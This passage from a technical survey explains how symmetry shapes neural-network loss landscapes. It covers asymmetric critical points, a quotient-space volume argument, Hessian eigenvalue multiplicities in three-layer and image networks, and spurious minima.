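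The construction works for any finite group of orthogonal maps and any point with trivial isotropy. *Overdetermined ODEs and Rigid Periodic States in Network Dynamics* (2021) has a lemma that gives suitable invariant bump functions. Adding deep enough dips to a network's loss would give it asymmetric minima without changing its symmetry group. A proof that spurious minima are symmetric must therefore use some property of the loss other than invariance.

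Asymmetric optima also occur in problems that nobody designed as counterexamples. *Symmetry breaking in minimum dissipation networks* (2025) studies optimal flow networks in a problem with 24 symmetries. Some optimal networks keep a three-fold or four-fold symmetry, but two others, a kite and a tree, keep none.

### Low degree can force symmetry

For some polynomials, the critical points are provably symmetric. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree k in n variables, with k ≤ n, and reordering the variables leaves f unchanged. Then f depends only on the power sums p_j = x₁ʲ + … + x_nʲ for j up to k, and p_k appears only in a term cp_k, where c is constant.

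At a critical point, the derivative with respect to each xᵢ is zero, which gives a polynomial equation of degree k − 1 in xᵢ with the same coefficients for every i. If c is not zero, this equation has at most k − 1 real solutions, so at least two of the n coordinates must be equal, and every critical point is symmetric.

At higher degrees there is room for asymmetric critical points. A rough count from Schneider's 2026 paper suggests when they should become common. A random polynomial of degree D in m variables has on the order of (D − 1)^(m/2) real critical points. For n particles in k dimensions, requiring two particles to coincide removes k variables, and there are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose the pair. The ratio of symmetric critical points to all critical points is then roughly

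n(n − 1) / (2(D − 1)^(k/2)).

For four particles in the plane and degree 14, this gives 6/13, or 46%, which would leave 54% asymmetric. In 100 searches on random invariant polynomials of this kind, 42% ended at asymmetric critical points.

### Other symmetry groups

*Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes* (Schneider, 2025) used gradient descent and Newton's method to test polynomial losses with other symmetry groups. Each loss adds up interactions between parts of a configuration. The projective plane in the table has seven points and seven lines of three points each.

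| Configuration | Number of symmetries | Critical points found without symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| A number at each point of the seven-point projective plane | 168 | none |
| A number at each corner of an octahedron | 48 | none |
| A number at each of six vertices joined in three pairs | 48 | none |
| Four particles in the plane | 24 | two of 8 |
| Seven particles in the plane | 5,040 | none of 30 |

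The result for the projective plane also held at high degree, when the interaction was the 100th power of an inner product. Larger projective planes and spaces of up to four dimensions gave the same result at lower degrees.

For the particles, a nontrivial isotropy group means at least two particles are in the same place. The pair energy r¹² − r⁸ is lowest at r ≈ 0.90 and allows particles to overlap. At most three particles in the plane can all be that distance apart, so in the lowest-energy state of four particles, two share one corner of an equilateral triangle and the other two occupy one corner each. Much of the symmetry here comes from this choice of energy. When Schneider used r² + 1/r² instead, overlaps became impossible and every isotropy group was trivial.

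Schneider then introduced the *edge isotropy group*, the permutations that preserve the interactions between pairs of particles. By this measure, every critical point had some symmetry, including the two exceptions in the table. The best arrangement of four repelling particles had eight symmetries. This kind of symmetry is a weaker property than the original one because it includes symmetries of the shape even if no particles coincide.

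The largest search used four particles and the pair energy ⟨x, y⟩⁸ − ⟨x, y⟩³. Apart from symmetric copies, gradient descent from 30 million starting points converged to only four arrangements, all with overlapping particles. Schneider lists all four as minima, but two of them are saddles, in which the particles form two groups in perpendicular directions. Turning one group slightly towards the other makes the inner products between them positive, and the cubic term then lowers the energy. Descent can still converge to such a saddle from the side where these inner products are negative. The search shows that any asymmetric minima attract very few starting points in this problem.

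### How much of the quotient space is real

In 2026 Schneider proposed a geometric reason for the lack of asymmetric critical points. Consider two numbers x and y and the group that swaps them. Every invariant polynomial f(x, y) can be written as a polynomial F(s, p) in the sum s = x + y and the product p = xy. The real quotient space is the plane of all real pairs (s, p).

Real values of x and y fill only the part of this plane where s² ≥ 4p. The rest corresponds to complex conjugate pairs, x = a + bi and y = a − bi. The symmetric configurations, with x = y, lie on the boundary curve s² = 4p.

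Let F_s and F_p be the partial derivatives of F. At a critical point of f,

F_s + yF_p = 0 and F_s + xF_p = 0.

Subtracting gives (x − y)F_p = 0. If x and y differ, then F_p = 0 and hence F_s = 0, so an asymmetric critical point of f must map to a critical point of F in the real part of the quotient. A symmetric critical point only has to satisfy F_s + xF_p = 0 on the boundary, and F need not have a critical point there.

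Schneider's theorem gives the size of the real part for any finite group G acting linearly. In a ball of any radius around the origin, real configurations fill exactly

1/#Inv(G)

of the real quotient space, where #Inv(G) is the number of group elements that are their own inverse, including the identity. The theorem measures volume using lengths in the space of complex configurations.

For two swapped coordinates, the identity and the swap are both their own inverses, so the fraction should be ½. The real pairs (x, y) form a plane, and so do the conjugate pairs a ± bi. A conjugate pair has |x|² + |y|² = 2a² + 2b², so √2·a and √2·b are ordinary Cartesian coordinates on the second plane. A disc of radius r has area πr² in either plane, and the swap identifies points two at a time in both. Each plane contributes πr²/2, so real configurations fill half of the total.

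The general proof works the same way. Each self-inverse element σ contributes the configurations x whose complex conjugate is σx. These sets all have the same volume, and only the identity's set consists of real configurations, so the real fraction is one over the number of self-inverse elements. This is 1/9,496 for S_10 and about one in 90 million for S_10 × S_10, the symmetry group of the 10 × 10 weight matrices above.

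### From volume to critical points

The theorem is about configurations and involves no loss function. To explain the experiments, Schneider also assumes that the critical points of F are spread over the quotient space roughly in proportion to volume. Few would then fall in the real part, and most critical points of f would have to be symmetric. Repeating the argument inside each fixed-point subspace, where a smaller group acts, would favour still larger isotropy groups.

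Invariance does not guarantee that this assumption holds. The function with two dips has both minima in the interior of the real part. F can also have so many critical points that some fall in a very small region. Schneider acknowledges that the volume is only a proxy for the true distribution of critical points, which would have to come from a specific random model.

The fraction also depends on how volume is measured. In the example with two numbers, if we use ordinary area in the (s, p) plane, real configurations fill about 93% of the square where s and p both lie between −100 and 100, instead of half. The argument has a further gap for ReLU networks, because it requires F to be defined at complex configurations. A polynomial is automatically defined there, but the ReLU loss is not a polynomial.

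Some of Schneider's numerical evidence is also unreliable. One experiment averaged random cubic polynomials over all reorderings of their five variables and added ‖x‖⁴ to keep them bounded below. About 39% of the reported critical points had five different coordinate values. The degree argument above still works with the extra term, so an exact critical point of such a function can have at most two different coordinate values. The searches accepted any point with a gradient norm below 0.1 and counted coordinates as different if they were more than 0.01 apart, so many searches must have stopped too early.

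### The 13-particle cluster

The Lennard-Jones potential is a standard model of atoms that attract each other at a distance and repel each other when close. For a cluster of 13 such atoms, a configuration is symmetric if some rotation or reflection maps it to itself with the atoms relabelled. Schneider extended the theorem to this setting, where real configurations fill only

1/(2³ · 568,504),

or about one part in 4.5 million, of the quotient space. If critical points followed volume, almost all of them would be symmetric. Yet, as noted earlier, about 94% of the known critical points have no symmetry, and neither do about 78% of the known local minima.

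The lowest state, however, is a regular icosahedron around a central atom, with 120 symmetries. The share of critical points that are symmetric also rises at low energies, to about 20% near the bottom of the landscape. Among the lowest known states of clusters with up to 150 atoms, about 83% have some symmetry.

Schneider suggests that F may slope steadily across the small real region, so that the lowest point lies on the region's boundary, where the symmetric configurations are, but has not yet defined such a slope precisely. The chemist David Wales gave an older, statistical explanation. In a symmetric cluster, many of the energy terms are equal, which increases the variance of their sum. For example, the sum of four random terms with variance 1 has variance 4 if the terms are independent, but 16 if they are equal. Symmetric configurations should therefore be more common at both very low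 and very high energies.

Both explanations concern the extremes of the landscape. In the teacher–student problem, the teacher already determines the symmetry of the lowest states, and the question is whether the minima above them have to be symmetric. In the 13-atom cluster, most of the minima above the lowest states are asymmetric.

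## Deeper networks and data without exact symmetry

In a network with three layers of weights, even the global minima can be asymmetric. The isotropy group of the weights then doesn't force any Hessian eigenvalues to repeat, but many still do. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani explains this by looking for symmetries of the Hessian itself. The approach also gives approximate results for data without exact symmetry.

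### Asymmetric weights with repeated eigenvalues

Consider a three-layer student without biases, W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x)), learning from the identity teacher. Let W₁ be the identity and W₃ a row of ones. Let W₂ have positive entries and columns that each sum to one, for example

```
0.4  0.1  0.2  0.3
0.3  0.2  0.5  0.1
0.2  0.6  0.2  0.2
0.1  0.1  0.1  0.4
```

The first hidden layer returns φ(x), which is never negative, so the ReLUs in the second hidden layer leave their inputs unchanged. The student therefore computes φ(x₁) + … + φ(x₄), the same function as the teacher.

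Every nontrivial reordering of the inputs and hidden units changes these weights, so their isotropy group is trivial. But 20 of the 36 Hessian eigenvalues are zero, three equal ¼ − 1/(2π) and two equal ¼ + 1/(2π). These two nonzero values are also Hessian eigenvalues at the global minimum of the two-layer network.

The first-order change in the output shows why. If the weight matrices change by E₁, E₂ and E₃, the output changes by

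Σ (E₁x)ᵢ over the units with xᵢ > 0, plus Σ qⱼφ(xⱼ) over all j,

where qⱼ is the sum of column j of E₂ plus entry j of E₃W₂. As at the two-layer global minimum, the curvature is the average square of this change. W₂ affects it only through the numbers qⱼ. When only W₁ changes, the output changes exactly as in the two-layer network.

The asymmetric weights that Arjevani found by training a three-layer student also give repeated Hessian eigenvalues.

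### Symmetries of the derivative

Arjevani's main example is a classification problem with two inputs. Each point comes, with equal probability, from a Gaussian distribution centred at (−1, −1) or one centred at (1, 1), both with unit variance in every direction. The network has two units in each hidden layer and one output for each class. If u is the second output minus the first, the network assigns the second class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, averaged over the data. The best possible choice is u = 2(x₁ + x₂), and the following weights achieve it for any positive a and b:

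```
W₁ =  1   1     W₂ =  1  -a     W₃ = -1   1
     -1  -1          -b   1           1  -1
```

Only the first unit in each hidden layer is active when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and only the second is active when it is negative. The numbers a and b never affect the output. If they differ, no reordering or rescaling of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged. Swapping the inputs does leave them unchanged, but the swap and the identity form a group of only two transformations, which does not force any eigenvalues to repeat.

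To find more symmetries, write δu for the first-order change in u when the weights change by E₁, E₂ and E₃. The predicted probabilities are correct for every input, so the terms containing second derivatives of the network average to zero. The curvature is then the average of p(1 − p)(δu)². Three transformations of the weight changes preserve this average:

1. Swapping x₁ and x₂ and also the columns of E₁ leaves δu the same, because the same units stay active. The data distribution is also unchanged when x₁ and x₂ are swapped. Swapping the columns of E₁ alone therefore preserves the average.
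2. Replacing x by −x and exchanging the class labels also preserves the data distribution. This exchanges the roles of the two units in each layer, so exchanging the changes to their weights, with suitable signs, preserves the average.
3. Some weights matter only when x₁ + x₂ is negative. Reversing the sign of every change to them reverses δu on those inputs, but (δu)² stays the same.

The first step combines a symmetry of the network's derivative with a symmetry of the data. Neither symmetry alone would give a symmetry of the Hessian. The second and third transformations generate D_4, the group of eight symmetries of a square. The first transformation adds C_2, a group of order two, so the full group is D_4 × C_2, which has 16 members.

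To see how this group produces pairs of eigenvalues, write the change as

δu = A|x₁ + x₂| + B(x₁ − x₂) when x₁ + x₂ > 0,

δu = A′|x₁ + x₂| + B′(x₁ − x₂) when x₁ + x₂ < 0.

The first symmetry rules out cross terms between A and B. The others make the curvature the same for A and A′, and the same for B and B′. Of the 12 eigenvalues, eight are zero, two are about 0.21 and two are about 0.12.

At some of the network's other global minima, not all of these transformations preserve the whole Hessian. Arjevani focused on the weights above because training with Adam consistently reached them.

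### Restoring the final bias

Biases in the hidden layers add a separate constant to δu on each half of the input plane. This gives a third pair of nonzero eigenvalues, and the D_4 × C_2 symmetry still holds. An output bias, however, can add the same constant on both halves. Reversing the sign on only one half is then no longer a symmetry, so the eigenvalue pairs can split.

Cauchy's interlacing theorem limits how far they can split. Changing both output biases equally has no effect on the probabilities, so only their difference adds a relevant direction to weight space. If the old eigenvalues are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and the new ones are μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, the theorem gives

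μ₁ ≥ λ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ λ₂ ≥ μ₃ ≥ …

If λ₁ = λ₂, then μ₂ must have the same value. One eigenvalue of each pair is therefore unchanged, and the other can only rise, at most to the value of the next pair up. The nonzero eigenvalues for the two Gaussians are approximately as follows.

| Without output biases | With output biases |
|---|---|
| 0.39 and 0.39 | 0.50 and 0.39 |
| 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| 0.048 and 0.048 | 0.056 and 0.048 |

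The middle pair remains because it comes from the difference x₁ − x₂, which is uncorrelated with a constant. The top pair becomes two separate large eigenvalues. In 2016, Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun observed two isolated eigenvalues in networks trained on this problem, and Arjevani's calculation offers a mechanism for them.

### Random class centres

With more than two classes, the data may have no useful symmetry. Arjevani considers k Gaussian classes in k dimensions, with centres drawn at random from a sphere, and analyses this problem by comparing it with a symmetric one.

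Let C be the matrix whose rows are the centres, with singular value decomposition C = PDQᵀ. Replacing D by the identity gives the nearest orthogonal matrix, U = PQᵀ, whose rows are the new centres. For example, two unit-length centres 60° apart each turn outwards by 15° and become perpendicular.

Every reordering of the perpendicular centres can be carried out by an orthogonal transformation of the inputs. The new data distribution therefore has the symmetry group S_k, acting on inputs and labels together. This symmetry, combined with symmetries of the network, gives a Hessian with few distinct eigenvalues. Arjevani uses a bias-free network with 2k units in each hidden layer and a particular set of optimal weights. The network has 8k² weights, and 4k² + 4k of the eigenvalues are zero at the symmetric reference. Only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero as k grows.

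One of the large eigenvalues has multiplicity k − 1. Returning to the random centres splits it into k − 1 separate outliers. For the 15 classes in Arjevani's example, the split produces 14 outliers. This would explain why Sagun and colleagues found in 2018 that the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes.

A matrix of random unit vectors may still be some distance from the nearest orthogonal matrix. For large k, its singular values spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 2, whereas those of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1. A general bound on how far eigenvalues can move is therefore loose, and the spectrum computed at k = 15 is more convincing evidence that the eigenvalues stay grouped.

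*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a linear network as the reference. It starts from the flat directions produced by that network's symmetries and gradually introduces a leaky ReLU. The paper tests this approach at a global minimum of a three-layer teacher–student problem with 20 inputs, 20 units in each hidden layer and three outputs. The Hessian eigenvalues at first follow a quadratic trend in the strength of the nonlinearity, but depart from it as the nonlinearity strengthens. At full strength, the eigenvectors still form two groups according to how strongly they overlap with the linear network's symmetry directions, although the groups are less completely separated than in a two-layer network.

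### Handwritten digits

The method is also harder to apply to trained networks because Hessian eigenvalues depend on how we measure distance in weight space. The function ½(x² + 4y²) is unchanged by the map (x, y) → (−2y, x/2), but its Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and 4. If we replace y with z = 2y, the function becomes ½(x² + z²), the map becomes a quarter turn, and both eigenvalues are 1. A symmetry forces repeated eigenvalues only if it preserves distances. Arjevani calls the splitting of repeated eigenvalues under other measures of distance *spectral refraction*.

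A simplified AlexNet, a convolutional image network, illustrates both effects. Arjevani gives it one channel per convolutional layer and applies it to the image version of the identity-teacher task. For 10 × 10 images and a distance measure that respects the symmetry, the layers after the first have 99 equal eigenvalues. Allowing the first layer's 3 × 3 filter to vary adds eight effective directions, but at least 91 of the 99 eigenvalues remain exactly equal by interlacing, however many layers follow. These 91 can differ under the ordinary distance.

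No reordering of the ten digits in MNIST exactly preserves the data, so Arjevani looks for an approximate symmetry in the hidden layers. For each permutation of the digits, a linear map sends each digit's average activation to that of the digit replacing it. If the activations for each digit cluster tightly around their average, this map nearly preserves the joint distribution of activations and labels. The rest of the network can then be analysed as a network with these activations as inputs.

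Arjevani tested this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST with the squared loss, examining the Hessian for the last layer and then for the last two layers. With a suitable distance measure, the eigenvalues formed narrow bands, as an approximate S_10 symmetry predicts. As the measure changed gradually to the ordinary one, the bands spread into the clusters usually seen in trained networks. This evidence is qualitative, and for the last two layers Arjevani fitted a change of coordinates to improve the match.

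The approximate symmetry also became stronger towards the final blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, and the activations for each digit became more tightly clustered. But the symmetry can strengthen without tight clustering. In a five-layer network for five Gaussian classes, it improved from layer to layer while the activations within each class stayed widely spread.

### Curvature at the ReLU's kink

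Researchers often estimate a Hessian by computing second derivatives for each example and averaging them. For ReLU networks this can give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. Arjevani's example is

F(w) = E[φ(X − w)],

where X has a standard normal distribution. For any single value of X, the graph of φ(X − w) consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink, w = X. The average of these second derivatives is zero. But F′(w) = −P(X > w), so F″(w) is the normal density at w, which is about 0.399 at w = 0. Each example misses the curvature at its kink, and adding more examples does not recover it.

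In a network's loss, the missing term is proportional to the average error at inputs on a kink. It vanishes at a global minimum where the student matches the teacher, but not necessarily at a spurious minimum. Omitting it can hide a saddle. When one ReLU unit splits into two, the descent directions that Safran and colleagues found come entirely from the kink, so averaging second derivatives over examples would show zero curvature along them. The closed formulas used for the two-layer families include this term.

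Arjevani's result for random starting weights leaves out the kink term to match how Sagun and colleagues computed their spectra. Averaging over the random weights restores the symmetry under reordering hidden units, whatever the data. With h units in each hidden layer, the average Hessian has an eigenvalue of multiplicity at least (h − 1)². In the two-Gaussian problem, this eigenvalue is at most 0.68/h. At h = 100, it is below 0.007 and accounts for 9,801 of the 10,602 eigenvalues. Arjevani also proved that, in a sufficiently wide network, almost all eigenvalues are close to zero for a single random draw of the weights.

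### Spurious minima beyond two layers

Most of these results describe the curvature at known global minima and do not provide a way to find spurious minima. When the isotropy group is trivial, there is no smaller system of equations to solve, even if the Hessian at the unknown point has a symmetry.

Some trained three-layer networks have partly symmetric weights. Arjevani trained one with seven inputs and five units in each hidden layer on data from seven Gaussian classes. The loss has the symmetry group S_7 × S_5 × S_5, which has about 73 million members, and the trained weights are approximately symmetric under the subgroup Δ(S_4 × S_1) × S_2, which has 48. The paper does not establish whether these weights are a global minimum. With only five units in each hidden layer, the network cannot represent the best classifier for seven classes in general position, so a loss above that classifier's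 would not show that the minimum is spurious.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may make the earlier method usable again. Citing an unpublished manuscript on three-layer networks, Arjevani reports that these connections can remove the flat directions that made the weights asymmetric, and that gradient descent then converges to fixed-point subspaces.

Huang and colleagues locate families of spurious minima, but in two-layer networks. The loss levels they predict match those reached by gradient flow when the student network has as many units as the teacher or one more. When the teacher had 17 units and the student had 19, most runs ended near zero loss.

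Some of the two-layer spurious minima extend to three layers. If a two-layer student with trainable outgoing weights v is at a spurious minimum for the identity teacher, and the entries of v are all positive, a three-layer student can use the same W₁, any W₂ with positive entries whose columns sum to the entries of v, and a row of ones as W₃. The second hidden layer's ReLUs stay active under small changes, so the student behaves like a two-layer network with outgoing weights W₃W₂. Small changes to the three weight matrices make only small changes to W₁ and W₃W₂, which cannot lower the loss. The student could still reach zero loss elsewhere, so the point is a spurious minimum. Since W₂ is largely arbitrary, most of these minima have a trivial isotropy group.

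This argument covers the type I and type II families above for d ≥ 9, and repeating it gives spurious minima at any greater depth. It does not show how often training reaches these minima, because standard random initialization gives weights of both signs. It also covers only minima at which every hidden layer after the first acts as a linear map, so minima at which the later ReLUs switch on and off need a separate analysis.
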